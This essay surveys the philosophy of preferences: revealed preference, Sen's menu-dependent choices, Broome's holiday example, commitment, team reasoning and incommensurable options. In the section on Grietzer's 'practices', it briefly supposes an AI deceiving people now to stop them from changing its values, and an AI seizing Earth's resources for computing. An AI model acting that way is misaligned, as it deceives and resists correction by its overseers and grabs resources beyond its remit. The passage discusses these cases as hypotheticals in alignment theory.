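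Hausman also presses the behaviourist on choices nobody has made. If he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, his preference can't consist in an actual choice. Thoma can appeal to what he would choose, but Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice, and that to make it we must attribute to him now a disposition to take the toast if he believed both were available. He regards a disposition that depends on belief in this way as a mentalist preference. The two positions are close here, because Thoma wants economists to say nothing about what produces the disposition, and Hausman's total evaluations also leave out most of the psychology.

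If "she prefers coffee" means only that she chooses coffee, it cannot explain why she chose it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) replies that a good explanation can unify many choices instead of citing a cause. Others have tried to show that one choice can cause another. Beck tests this on the independence axiom, by which someone who picks coffee over tea should also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If we could move her hand so that she took the tea, and change nothing else, we would have no reason to expect her to switch to the coin toss for tea. She would switch if we changed whatever had led her to choose coffee. A behaviourist may object that a forced movement is not a choice, but telling the two apart requires some view of what she was trying to do.

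A mentalist can use evidence other than choices to predict what people will choose, as an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala shows. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will contribute and is sorry that the fair won't happen, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to expect he would pay if his neighbours did. A behaviourist would discover this difference once the neighbours started paying, but would have no obvious reason to treat regret as evidence beforehand.

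Some preferences concern things that nobody gets to choose. A voter chooses only her own vote, but to predict how she will vote among new candidates, we need to know whom she wants to govern. Players in a game likewise need preferences over outcomes that depend partly on their opponents. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal, and that it already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

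Hausman accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the form of belief-dependent dispositions, with causes quite unlike those in people. He therefore limits his mentalism to human preferences.

### When the menu changes the choice

In 1993, Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If the basket had also held a second apple, she would have taken the first. Her choice between the first apple and nothing therefore depends on whether another apple is available, which violates Sen's condition alpha.

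In Sen's other case, an acquaintance invites someone to tea. She has tea when the only alternative is going away, but goes away when he also offers cocaine. Her choices also violate alpha, but for a different reason. The offer of cocaine changes what she believes about her host, and so what she expects tea with him to be like, whereas a second apple changes what the guest would be doing by taking one, since it would no longer be the last.

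Neither person has done anything unreasonable. Sen concluded that we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person meets any condition of consistency. Two statements can contradict each other on their own, but taking an apple on Monday and leaving one on Tuesday conflict only if we assume something about what the person is trying to achieve. The guest's choices would be puzzling if she wanted as much fruit as possible, but they make sense if she also wants to be polite.

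Dietrich and List discuss a version in which the guest always avoids the largest apple. They note that several explanations fit such choices: the guest may follow a norm of politeness, want the host's approval, or have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. These explanations predict different answers if we ask the guest for her reasons, and they can also predict different behaviour elsewhere. A guest who only wanted approval might take the largest apple once the host had left the room. A behaviourist can use that behaviour as evidence, because it is another choice, but Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction on evidence would rule out the guest's own explanation.

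### Redescribing the options

A behaviourist can also defend alpha by saying that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options. The guest then never rejects something that she accepts elsewhere, so her choices are consistent. Unfortunately, this defence can excuse almost anyone. John Broome's example of 1991 concerns a man called Maurice, who is deciding how to spend a holiday:

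| Maurice's options | His choice | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

He seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity. Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home. It is cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. With the two separated, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

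home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that anyone with cyclical preferences can escape the charge of intransitivity by distinguishing an option compared with one thing from the same option compared with another. We could also include the day, the city and everything else on offer in each option's description. Schwarz points out that no option would then appear in two different choices, so we could never learn anything about consistency from observing choices. Transitivity would rule nothing out, for the same reason that any behaviour, including an AI system's, maximises some utility function if we are free to choose the descriptions.

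Economists usually avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as the same thing. The shopper who bought coffee and tea violated GARP only because we treated a packet of coffee in the first week and a packet in the second as the same good. Schwarz objects that people care about more than bundles of goods, so utility functions over bundles often misrepresent what they value.

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains is cowardly, and cowardice is a reason to prefer one evening at home to another, Maurice's preferences are transitive. If the only difference is which other brochure was on the table, he has no such reason and his preferences remain cyclic. We get the same result if we keep the detailed descriptions but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that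 differ only in trivial ways. Either way, transitivity constrains preferences only if some differences are irrational to care about.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid judging what it is rational to care about. Philip Pettit distinguishes two outcomes when they differ in some quality the agent cares about, and he doesn't define caring in terms of preferences over outcomes. A behaviourist can't use that rule, because it relies on an attitude other than choice. James Dreier distinguishes two outcomes when the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. This seems to suit a behaviourist better, but Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, since each requires a different alternative. He could choose which of two friends to telephone, knowing that one would propose Rome and the other mountaineering. But if the second friend proposed mountaineering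 he would go, so neither call would lead to the cowardly way of staying at home.

Thoma's requirement does apply to choices, since the description of an option must include any feature that would change them. For Maurice, one such feature is whether the alternative to staying at home is Rome or mountaineering. The requirement therefore counts staying at home as two different options for him, and it would do the same for someone who chose in a circle for no reason. It prevents people like the polite guest from being wrongly classed as inconsistent, but the theory can then no longer detect real inconsistency in people who choose in a circle.

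A behaviourist may be able to accept Broome's rule, because reasons are not mental states and an economist could adopt a standard of what it is sensible to care about. But a behaviourist would have trouble applying it. A second traveller might make the same three choices as Maurice without being afraid of mountains or thinking that staying at home would be cowardly. Under Broome's rule, Maurice may be rational and the other man irrational, because they differ in what they fear and believe. Anyone who thinks that preferences consist entirely of choices must treat the two men alike.

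Behaviourists can still choose a description of the options that suits their purpose, such as packets of coffee, and test whether people's choices fit the axioms under it. If the choices don't fit, either the description or the axioms may be at fault. This method is often good enough for predicting demand, but it doesn't justify calling Maurice irrational.

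## Whether acting for reasons is acting on a preference

Maurice could give a reason for each of his holiday choices: he was afraid of mountains, bored by sightseeing and unwilling to be a coward. On Hausman's account, such reasons help to form a preference, which together with Maurice's beliefs determines what he does. Some philosophers think this account misses what makes an action rational. In *What Do Expressions of Preference Express*, Robert Brandom sets out a view on which a preference may cause a choice but can't justify it. He cites Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that someone who explains an action by saying "I just wanted to, that's all" hasn't given a reason for it.

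A defender of the standard theory can accept this and reply that a ranking sums up the agent's reasons once she has weighed them. Critics have argued in several ways that a ranking can't do that.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. Someone who suffers when others suffer has a selfish reason to help them, so this kind of concern, which Sen called sympathy, is consistent with the assumption. Suppose a man learns that a government is torturing prisoners. If the news makes him ill, he feels sympathy. If he feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, he has what Sen called a commitment. He may act on it even if he knows that doing nothing would leave him better off.

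Sen also tells a story about two boys who find two apples. One takes the larger, and the other protests that he would have taken the smaller. The first boy asks why his friend is complaining, since he has the apple he would have chosen. If the second boy would have chosen it out of sympathy, because he enjoyed his friend's pleasure, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness, even though it would have left him worse off.

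Sen concluded that commitment involves "counterpreferential choice", in which a person knowingly passes over the option that is best for her. He wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if she has no use for the distinctions between her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour, all of which economists had been representing with a single ranking.

Sen's remedy was to rank the rankings. A smoker can compare the ranking that guides what he buys with the one he would have if he didn't enjoy smoking. If he wishes he had the non-smoker's tastes, he has what Sen called a meta-ranking. John Harsanyi had earlier given each person two orderings, one personal and one ethical. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen pointed out that this provides no basis for choosing when they conflict. A meta-ranking does put one ordering above the other, though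 the smoker can know which is better and still smoke.

### Hausman's reply and its cost

Hausman replies that Sen uses "preference" in more than one sense. If it means a ranking by personal welfare, people do sometimes choose against their preferences. If it means a total evaluation, the man who tries to stop the torture has taken into account his own comfort and the wrong done to the prisoners, and he prefers to act. His commitment is one of the considerations behind that preference. Meta-rankings needn't be a problem either, since the smoker can have preferences about which tastes to have.

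If preferences include commitments, as they do on this reply, an economist can't assume that getting what she chose makes a person better off. Hausman accepts this, and thinks preferences are evidence about welfare only when people are well informed and are judging what is good for themselves.

The claim that people choose what they most prefer also rules out very little, because whatever moved them already counts towards the preference. Completeness and transitivity still restrict total rankings, so the theory isn't empty, but it does little to predict how a committed person will respond to a change. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. If the fine had simply added to parents'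 guilt about being late, they should have become more punctual. Probably they had felt obliged to be on time, and came to see the fine as the price of a service. Hausman can say that the fine changed the considerations behind their ranking, but to predict this, an economist would have needed to know that the parents were acting on an obligation.

Sen later argued that people can even act on goals that aren't their own. In Sen's example, an airline passenger is enjoying the sun when his neighbour asks him to lower the blind so that he can see his screen to play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time, but he lowers the blind. Philip Pettit objected that anyone who acts intentionally is pursuing some goal of his own, and that the passenger's goal is to accommodate his neighbour. That seems right, but his sense of "goal" is so broad that it covers two different kinds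 of passenger. One who wanted his neighbour to enjoy the game might offer him a spare battery, while one who was only respecting his neighbour's wishes probably wouldn't.

### One concept for three purposes

Elizabeth Anderson's *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), a comment on Sen's work, extends the complaint. Economists use preferences to explain behaviour, define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and call an act rational if it satisfies the agent's preferences as far as possible. Suppose a woman eats last and least because her family expects it of wives. If her choice shows that she prefers the small meal, it follows that the meal is good for her and that she was rational to take it, whether or not she is hungry or has any good reason to follow the custom. Hausman's reply blocks the conclusion about her welfare but leaves open whether her reasons were good,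 which he would regard as a separate question from whether her preferences are consistent.

Anderson explains committed action by reasons that members of a group can share. In her view, which principle of choice is rational depends on who the agent takes herself to be. An agent who sees herself as an isolated individual asks "What should I do?", and may be right to maximise her own expected utility. An agent who identifies with a group asks "What should we do?" and then does her part.

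Suppose two farmers share a blocked irrigation ditch. Each can spend a day clearing it, at a cost of $40 to herself, which adds $30 to the harvest on each farm. If both work, each gains $20. If only one works, she loses $10 and her neighbour gains $30. Whatever her neighbour does, a farmer makes $10 more by staying at home, so two farmers who each maximise their own income leave the ditch blocked. Sen observed in a 1974 paper that people in this position would do better, even by their own preferences, if they all acted as if they had different ones. Anderson later gave them a reason to do so. Clearing the ditch together is the best thing the two farmers can do jointly, so each farmer who thinks of them as a group has reason to help.

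A defender of preferences can explain this more simply by saying that the farmers care about each other. A day's work costs $40 and yields $60 in total, so a farmer who prefers a larger total will work whatever her neighbour does.

However, this explanation doesn't apply to every cooperation problem. Suppose two farmers can each go to one of two ditches, and each ditch takes two people to clear. Clearing the north ditch is worth $50 to each farmer and clearing the south ditch is worth $20, but they can't talk beforehand. Both should go north. Yet a farmer who asks which act best satisfies her preferences, given what her neighbour will do, should go north if she expects him to go north and south if she expects him to go south, and he faces the same question about her. Caring about the total makes no difference, because their interests already coincide. A farmer who instead asks what the two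 of them should do gets the answer directly. Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold have developed this reasoning into a theory of "team reasoning". A defender of preferences can still say that each farmer goes north because people generally pick the better ditch, but he hasn't derived that fact about behaviour from their preferences.

Some experimental evidence suggests that group identity matters. In 1988 Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell reported experiments in which people could keep a sum of money or give it up so that others would gain a larger amount. Talking beforehand made people much more generous when the money went to members of the group they had talked with, but had little effect when it went to strangers in another group. A general concern for other people would not explain that difference.

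The weakness of Anderson's account is that people belong to many groups. A farmer who thinks of herself as a neighbour has reason to clear the ditch, but if she thinks of herself first as a member of her family, she may have reason to stay at home. If her neighbour doesn't see the two of them as a group, doing her part costs her $10. The account needs a way of telling which identities are reasonable. We can't find one by asking what is rational for "us", because we have to know who "we" are before we can answer that.

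### Weighing desires and judging them

Charles Taylor's *What Is Human Agency?*, collected in 1985, contrasts two ways of deliberating. In what he calls weak evaluation, someone choosing between an éclair and a mille-feuille only has to find out which she feels like eating, and she gives up the other only because she can't have both. In strong evaluation, someone refuses to act out of spite because she thinks spite is contemptible, though she may feel it strongly and may be able to indulge it without giving up anything else she wants. Taylor argues that a person who never evaluated strongly would lack a kind of depth that we think essential to being human.

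Meta-rankings don't capture Taylor's contrast. A man may wish he preferred lentils to steak because lentils are cheaper. He has ranked his rankings, but by the same kind of weighing he would use to choose a pastry.

Strong evaluators can have perfectly good preference orderings. The filmgoer who always put rows before columns had a utility function, and so could a person who always put honour before comfort. Taylor can accept this, because his contrast concerns how people arrive at a ranking, which shows in how they revise it. If a woman decides that her colleague's caution was prudent, not cowardly, she thinks she had misjudged him, but if she stops liking éclairs, she doesn't conclude that she was wrong to like them. A preference ordering can record both changes, but not this difference between them.

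Taylor also argues that our choices can't create the claims that things have on us. He takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and leaving to join the Resistance. For Sartre, the man can settle the matter only by choosing. Taylor answers that if the choice created the obligation, the man could escape his dilemma by deciding that one of the claims didn't count. He can't do that, because he recognises both claims before he chooses. If he leaves, a behaviourist will record a preference for leaving, though on Taylor's view his mother's claim may have been just as strong.

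### Why anyone would care about the axioms

A person might accept that her reasons come before her preferences and still want those preferences to satisfy the axioms, but it is hard to say why she should. If her utility function is only a representation of her preferences, she can't answer that she will get more utility, because she has no utility function until her preferences satisfy the axioms. Lara Buchak, in a handbook chapter on decision theory, distinguishes the instruction to maximise the expectation of the utility function you have from the instruction to be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise. Obeying the axioms is equivalent only to following the second instruction, and an agent may reasonably ask why she should follow it.

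The philosopher David Velleman answers this problem in *The Story of Rational Action*, an essay in his book *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, by arguing that the axioms help an agent make sense of herself. If a traveller's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms, she can explain all her choices by how much she values each destination and how likely she thinks she is to get there. Otherwise, no explanation of that form fits, and she may find it hard to say what she is after.

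Velleman thinks that a desire for this kind of understanding is part of being an agent. In his *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he says that an agent wants to know at any time what he is doing, and that he achieves this mainly by knowing beforehand what he is about to do. So it would be a mistake to treat self-understanding as one more item in a person's ranking, which she could trade for a nicer holiday. In 2006, David Enoch objected to theories of this type that a person could ask why she should be an agent at all. She might be content to be a "shmagent", who lacks the aim that the theory builds into agency but is otherwise like an agent.

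Even if everyone wants to be intelligible, the axioms may be the wrong standard. The students who chose in line with the Allais paradox violated independence, but they could easily explain that they didn't want to give up a sure $3,000. An applicant who can't rank two jobs, and so picks one, also makes sense to herself. Somebody who always chooses the most painful option can satisfy every axiom, yet most people would find her baffling. Velleman's argument gives an agent a reason to want her choices to be coherent in some way that she can understand. The axioms describe one such way, and he would need a further argument to show that a rational agent must adopt it.

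In *How We Get Along*, Velleman adds that people understand themselves more easily if they also try to be understood by others. This favours taking part in a shared way of life, with activities that everyone recognises.

### Practices instead of goals

In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient that also centers on shared activities, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people follow practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, rather than directing their actions at final goals. He adapts the term "practice" from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice includes its own standards for judging what people do in it, and doing well by those standards tends to make more good work possible. Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to further good work of many kinds. A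 mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, which Grietzer generalizes as "promote x x-ingly".

Someone whose goal was to maximise the amount of excellent mathematics would act differently in some cases. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give $100 billion to mathematical research if a famous mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for the field than a fine theorem, but nobody would call it excellent mathematics. He thinks that in more ordinary circumstances, keeping to the methods of a practice is good for the practice. He cites Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably resort to fraud.

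Grietzer challenges a common assumption in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the alignment papers in its sample relied on some form of utility maximisation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) criticises the field for treating human preferences as basic. Grietzer proposes training AI systems to treat qualities such as honesty and kindness as practices that apply to everything they do. An AI that wanted to maximise its lifetime honesty might deceive people today to stop them from making it less honest tomorrow, whereas one that treated honesty as a practice would use only honest means to try to stay honest.

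The practice might not limit an AI as much as Grietzer hopes. He admits it is hard to say whether an AI mathematician that seized the Earth's resources for computing power would still be doing mathematics, and he relies on virtues like kindness to rule out seizing them. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, give some reason to be cautious about training AI for virtue. They fine-tuned models using ideas from Aristotelian ethics and found that encouraging attitudes that would be good for the AI itself conflicted with lowering existential risk. They did not test Grietzer's formula, though, and training an AI to be honest by honest means need not involve training it to flourish.

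A sceptic may suspect that "promote x x-ingly" just renames a complicated preference. Grietzer's own formalisation supports the suspicion. His agent adds together two utilities, one for the kindness of her present act and one for the kindness she expects from herself in future. Both have upper limits, and the limit on future kindness is lower. Suppose the present act is scored from 0 to 10 and future kindness from 0 to 3. The agent will let the kindness of her present act fall from 9 to 8 if this raises the future score from 1 to 3, since her total rises from 10 to 11. But she will never let it fall from 9 to 5, because she would lose 4 points and future kindness can add at most 3. She is maximising expected utility, and her preferences can be complete and transitive.

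Grietzer concedes in a note that the theory can describe such agents, though with an "unnatural-looking" utility function. He uses "consequentialist" to mean an agent who hardly cares, other things being equal, whether a course of events includes this particular act of hers, whereas the agent in the example cares a great deal. So she has a preference ordering like anyone else, but hers depends unusually heavily on how she acts.

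Grietzer's more ambitious claim is that agents like this are easier to train and more stable than agents with goals. He supports it with general arguments about learning and natural selection, not experiments. A reader commenting on the essay objects that Grietzer never says what excellence would be for a machine. If the nature of a machine is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which restricts nothing.

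The idea of a practice causes more difficulty for a fixed utility function. Tao says mathematicians should keep updating and debating what counts as good mathematics as their field develops. A utility function written today would rank future work by today's standards. One could write it to follow whatever standards mathematicians later adopt, but then it wouldn't help mathematicians decide which standards to adopt.

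## Options that cannot be ranked

Taylor thought that Sartre's young man might face equally strong claims from his mother and the Resistance. If the two claims were exactly equal, any small addition to one side should settle the matter. Suppose he hears that the Resistance will also give him a warm coat. He now has one more reason to leave and no new reason to stay, yet it would be strange if the coat decided the matter. Philosophers have turned this observation into the main argument against completeness.

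### The small-improvement argument

The best-known version comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 described a person equally suited to being a lawyer or a clarinettist. The philosopher Ruth Chang later added a pay rise of ten dollars. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reduce such arguments to three premises, which in Chang's version are:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
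2. The clarinet career with an extra $10 is better than the original clarinet career.
3. The clarinet career with an extra $10 is not better than the law career.

The original careers are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than the original clarinet career would also be better than the law career, which premise 3 denies. So neither career is better, and they aren't equal. Raz called such options incommensurable, applying the word to a pair of options rather than to the values behind them. One could also say there is a gap between the careers, like a preferential gap but in their value rather than in anyone's attitudes.

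The same argument was made earlier about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. That version replaces "better" with "preferred" and concludes that an agent with these attitudes has incomplete preferences, provided they are transitive. This may not make her irrational, because if neither career is better and they aren't equal, there is no correct ranking for her to have missed. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann, quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational agents.

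### What happens as the salary rises

If the clarinettist's wage rises in $10 steps, from one at which the law career is clearly better to one at which the clarinet career is clearly better, philosophers disagree about how the careers compare at the wages in between. Raz holds that the careers have no ranking there. Chang holds that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague. On the epistemic view, one career is better or they are equal, but we don't know which. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, propose that several rankings are permissible.

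| View | The premises | As the clarinet salary rises |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (Raz) | All true | Law is better, then neither is better and they are not equal, then the clarinet is better |
| Parity (Chang) | All true | The same, except that in the middle stretch the careers are on a par |
| Vagueness (Broome) | 1 and 3 are not definitely true, and cannot be true together | Law is better, then it is indeterminate which is better, then the clarinet is better |
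| Epistemic | 1 or 3 is false | Law is better up to one exact salary, which we cannot identify, and the clarinet is better beyond it |
| Several rankings (Hájek and Rabinowicz) | All true | The share of permissible rankings that put the clarinet first climbs from none to all |

Chang agrees with Raz that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable, because she thinks two things can compare in a fourth way besides better, worse and equally good. Her argument, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses an imagined series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make comparable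 things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, must be comparable with Mozart. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable.

Luke Elson noted in 2014 that her reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who relies on this repeatedly will end up calling a single grain a heap.

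It also isn't clear how much parity helps the person choosing. Chang holds that a choice needs the support of some comparison between the options, so an agent with incomparable careers before her could not choose rationally. Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no available option be better than the one chosen. By that standard she may take either career, whether they are on a par or incomparable. (The money-pump argument for completeness asks whether a series of such choices could leave her worse off.)

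Broome treats "better" as a vague word, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. He also argues that this vagueness rules out gaps. Suppose a gap had a vague upper edge. At some salary near that edge, the law career would definitely not be better, while it would be unclear whether the clarinet career was. Broome thinks this difference would be enough to make the clarinet career better, so its status wouldn't be unclear after all. Any gap would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe.

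Dorr and colleagues share Broome's conclusion but reject this argument. In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it is unclear whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By Broome's principle, the statue is therefore heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, it is lighter than the bronze and crown together. If the bronze weighs 100 kilograms and the crown weighs 5, the statue must weigh between 100 and 105 kilograms, which would mean that it includes only part of the crown, and nobody thinks that. Without the principle, it can be unclear where a gap in the ranking begins or ends, and Raz himself thought that some comparisons were indeterminate and others impossible.

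On the epistemic view, which Forrester defended in 2022, people accept the premises because they mistake not knowing which career is better for knowing that neither is. If the law career is in fact slightly better, premise 1 is false. If the careers are exactly equal, premise 3 is false, because the raise would make the clarinet career better. If the clarinet career is already better, premises 1 and 3 are both false. A difficulty for this view is that one particular $10 raise must stop the law career from being better, though nothing about that raise seems special.

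Hájek and Rabinowicz count one career as better than another only if everyone ought to prefer it, that is, only if every permissible ranking puts it higher. Several rankings can be permissible because there are several acceptable ways to weigh music against money. Suppose there are five, and they put the clarinet career first once it pays more than $40,000, $45,000, $50,000, $55,000 and $60,000 respectively. At $47,000, two of them put it first. At $58,000 four do, and above $60,000 all five do, so it is better. When nearly all the permissible rankings put one option higher than another, Hájek and Rabinowicz call it "almost better".

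This explains why the difficulty of comparisons varies by degrees, which a uniform middle stretch does not. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Hájek and Rabinowicz find it a little easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, easier still to rank him above Schumann, and clearly right to rank him above Salieri.

Broome could treat the same five salaries as five ways of making "better" precise. At $47,000, he could then say that one career is at least as good as the other, because this is true on all five, though it is indeterminate which career that is. Hájek and Rabinowicz would say that neither career is at least as good as the other.

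A long run of near-improvements can also make things worse. In one example, a few people spend their lives listening to Bach, a larger number to Strauss, a still larger number to Kenny G, and a huge number to the local army band. On every permissible ranking, a larger audience makes up for slightly worse music unless the change turns the music into muzak. The three rankings differ on whether muzak begins with Strauss, Kenny G or the band. Each step is therefore an improvement on two of the three rankings, but Bach ranks above the band on all three. With 101 audiences and 100 rankings, each step can be an improvement on 99 rankings even though the first audience ranks above the last on all 100.

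Hájek and Rabinowicz use this result against an argument that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) consider Hájek and Rabinowicz's proposal a step forward but think it can avoid that conclusion only "at great cost".

Dorr and colleagues object to the proposal's definition of "better", on which one option is better than another only if everyone is required to prefer it. Suppose some permissible rankings put the clarinet first, others rank the two careers equally, and none puts law first. Then everyone ought to rank the clarinet at least as high as law, so the clarinet is at least as good as law, but law is not at least as good as the clarinet. Ordinarily that would make the clarinet better. But nobody is required to prefer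 it, so on this definition it isn't better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result.

### Many values and full information

Premise 2 is easy to accept because the raise improves the clarinet career in one respect and changes nothing else. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the rule that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. When each option is better in some respect, this rule doesn't rank them, and ranking them requires a rate of exchange between the values. If several rates are reasonable, the ranking is likely to have gaps.

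Someone with many values doesn't necessarily have a gap in their ranking, though. The filmgoer who cared about both rows and columns could still rank all 2,000 seats. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which serve different values but are not hard to rank. Gaps can also arise with only one value. If pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, as John Stuart Mill thought, two pleasures might be incomparable even if nothing but pleasure mattered. Regret is not good evidence of a gap either, because someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

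A gap in a ranking need not come from ignorance. Wang supposes that Sartre's student knows exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer without him. The choice would still be hard, because he would have to weigh one against the other. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, add that asking friends or experts wouldn't settle such questions. Derek Parfit thought that many things are only imprecisely equal in value, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

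A defender of the epistemic view can answer that the student still doesn't know how much each consideration matters. The ranking of values could then be complete even if the student's preferences are not. If he can't discover the ranking, he may still prefer neither option, with or without the coat.

An agent can have a gap in her preferences without being confused. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a rule that weakly prefers one option to another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it is two or more points behind on any criterion. Suppose an agent gives law 1 point for pay, 1 for security and 0 for creativity, and gives the clarinet 0, 0 and 2. She does not weakly prefer the clarinet, because it does worse on pay and security, and she does not weakly prefer law, because it is two points behind on creativity.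 Her preferences have a gap here even though her rule is clear and she has all the information she needs to apply it.

### Friendship and money

Raz thought that some gaps in how people rank their options help make certain relationships possible. Suppose a stranger offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month. The man will probably be indignant, which Raz traced partly to what the exchange would symbolise. Raz held that being someone's companion or friend requires believing that the relationship can't be weighed against money, so anyone who would name a price is not capable of that kind of relationship.

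Raz thought that a person who gave up companionship for money would only be choosing a different kind of life, which might be fulfilling in other ways. He did not mean that friendship is worth more than any sum, since that would make her choice a mistake.

An observer would struggle to tell Raz's friend from someone who ranks friendship above everything else. Both turn down every offer of money, so their choices fit a complete ranking with friendship at the top. The small-improvement test doesn't separate them, because neither ever seems undecided. They differ in what they think of a person who takes the money, which a record of their choices wouldn't show.

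Chang objects that, on Raz's account, whether two things are incommensurable depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz could accept this, since friendship may itself depend on conventions. A more serious problem is that Raz's argument shows at most that friends must believe in incommensurability, and a belief can be necessary for friendship without being true.

Elizabeth Anderson avoids that difficulty by asking what a comparison would be for. She thinks that someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what they owe to their mother and their friend, not which is worth more. When comparing the overall value of two goods serves no practical purpose, she holds that there is no truth about which is better. Chang replies that people sometimes need to make such comparisons.

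### The argument from language

Dorr and colleagues argue that the logic of words like "better" rules out gaps in value. Their principle, Comparability, applies to every comparative. If two things can have a given quality to some degree, then one of them has it at least as much as the other. (The condition excludes cases like the number five, which isn't as blue as anything.)

Their evidence is how people reason. When we are told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude at once that Kyle's is better. If there were gaps in the ranking, this conclusion could be false. We don't reason this way about relations that plainly have gaps. A carburettor isn't part of a computer, but nobody concludes that the computer is part of the carburettor.

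An opponent could say that people who use the phrase "as good as" take for granted that the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply that we can say "Taylor will only get an A minus even if her paper is as good as Kyle's" without assuming anything about how the papers compare. The suggestion would also undermine the small-improvement argument, because anyone who asserted its first premise would be taking for granted that the careers were comparable, which is what the argument is supposed to disprove.

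Another of their arguments starts from the platitude that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose a clarinet career is good if it pays at least $50,000 and not good otherwise, and compare one that pays $49,995 with one that pays $50,005. If the small-improvement argument works, there should be some law career that can't be ranked against either. But if that law career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, it can be ranked against one of them. The same problem arises at the thresholds for "very good" and "one of the best".

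Defenders of gaps could say that no gap crosses one of these lines. But music is no easier to weigh against money at $50,000 than at $45,000, and if the small-improvement argument fails at one salary, it is hard to trust at another. Defenders could instead deny the platitude, as Johan Gustafsson did in 2020. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) also defends gaps against the arguments based on it. The platitude may appeal to us because we can tell whether a career is good only when it is well away from the line, too far for a gap to cross it. Dorr and colleagues answer that general statements of the same kind seem just as obvious, such as that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy.

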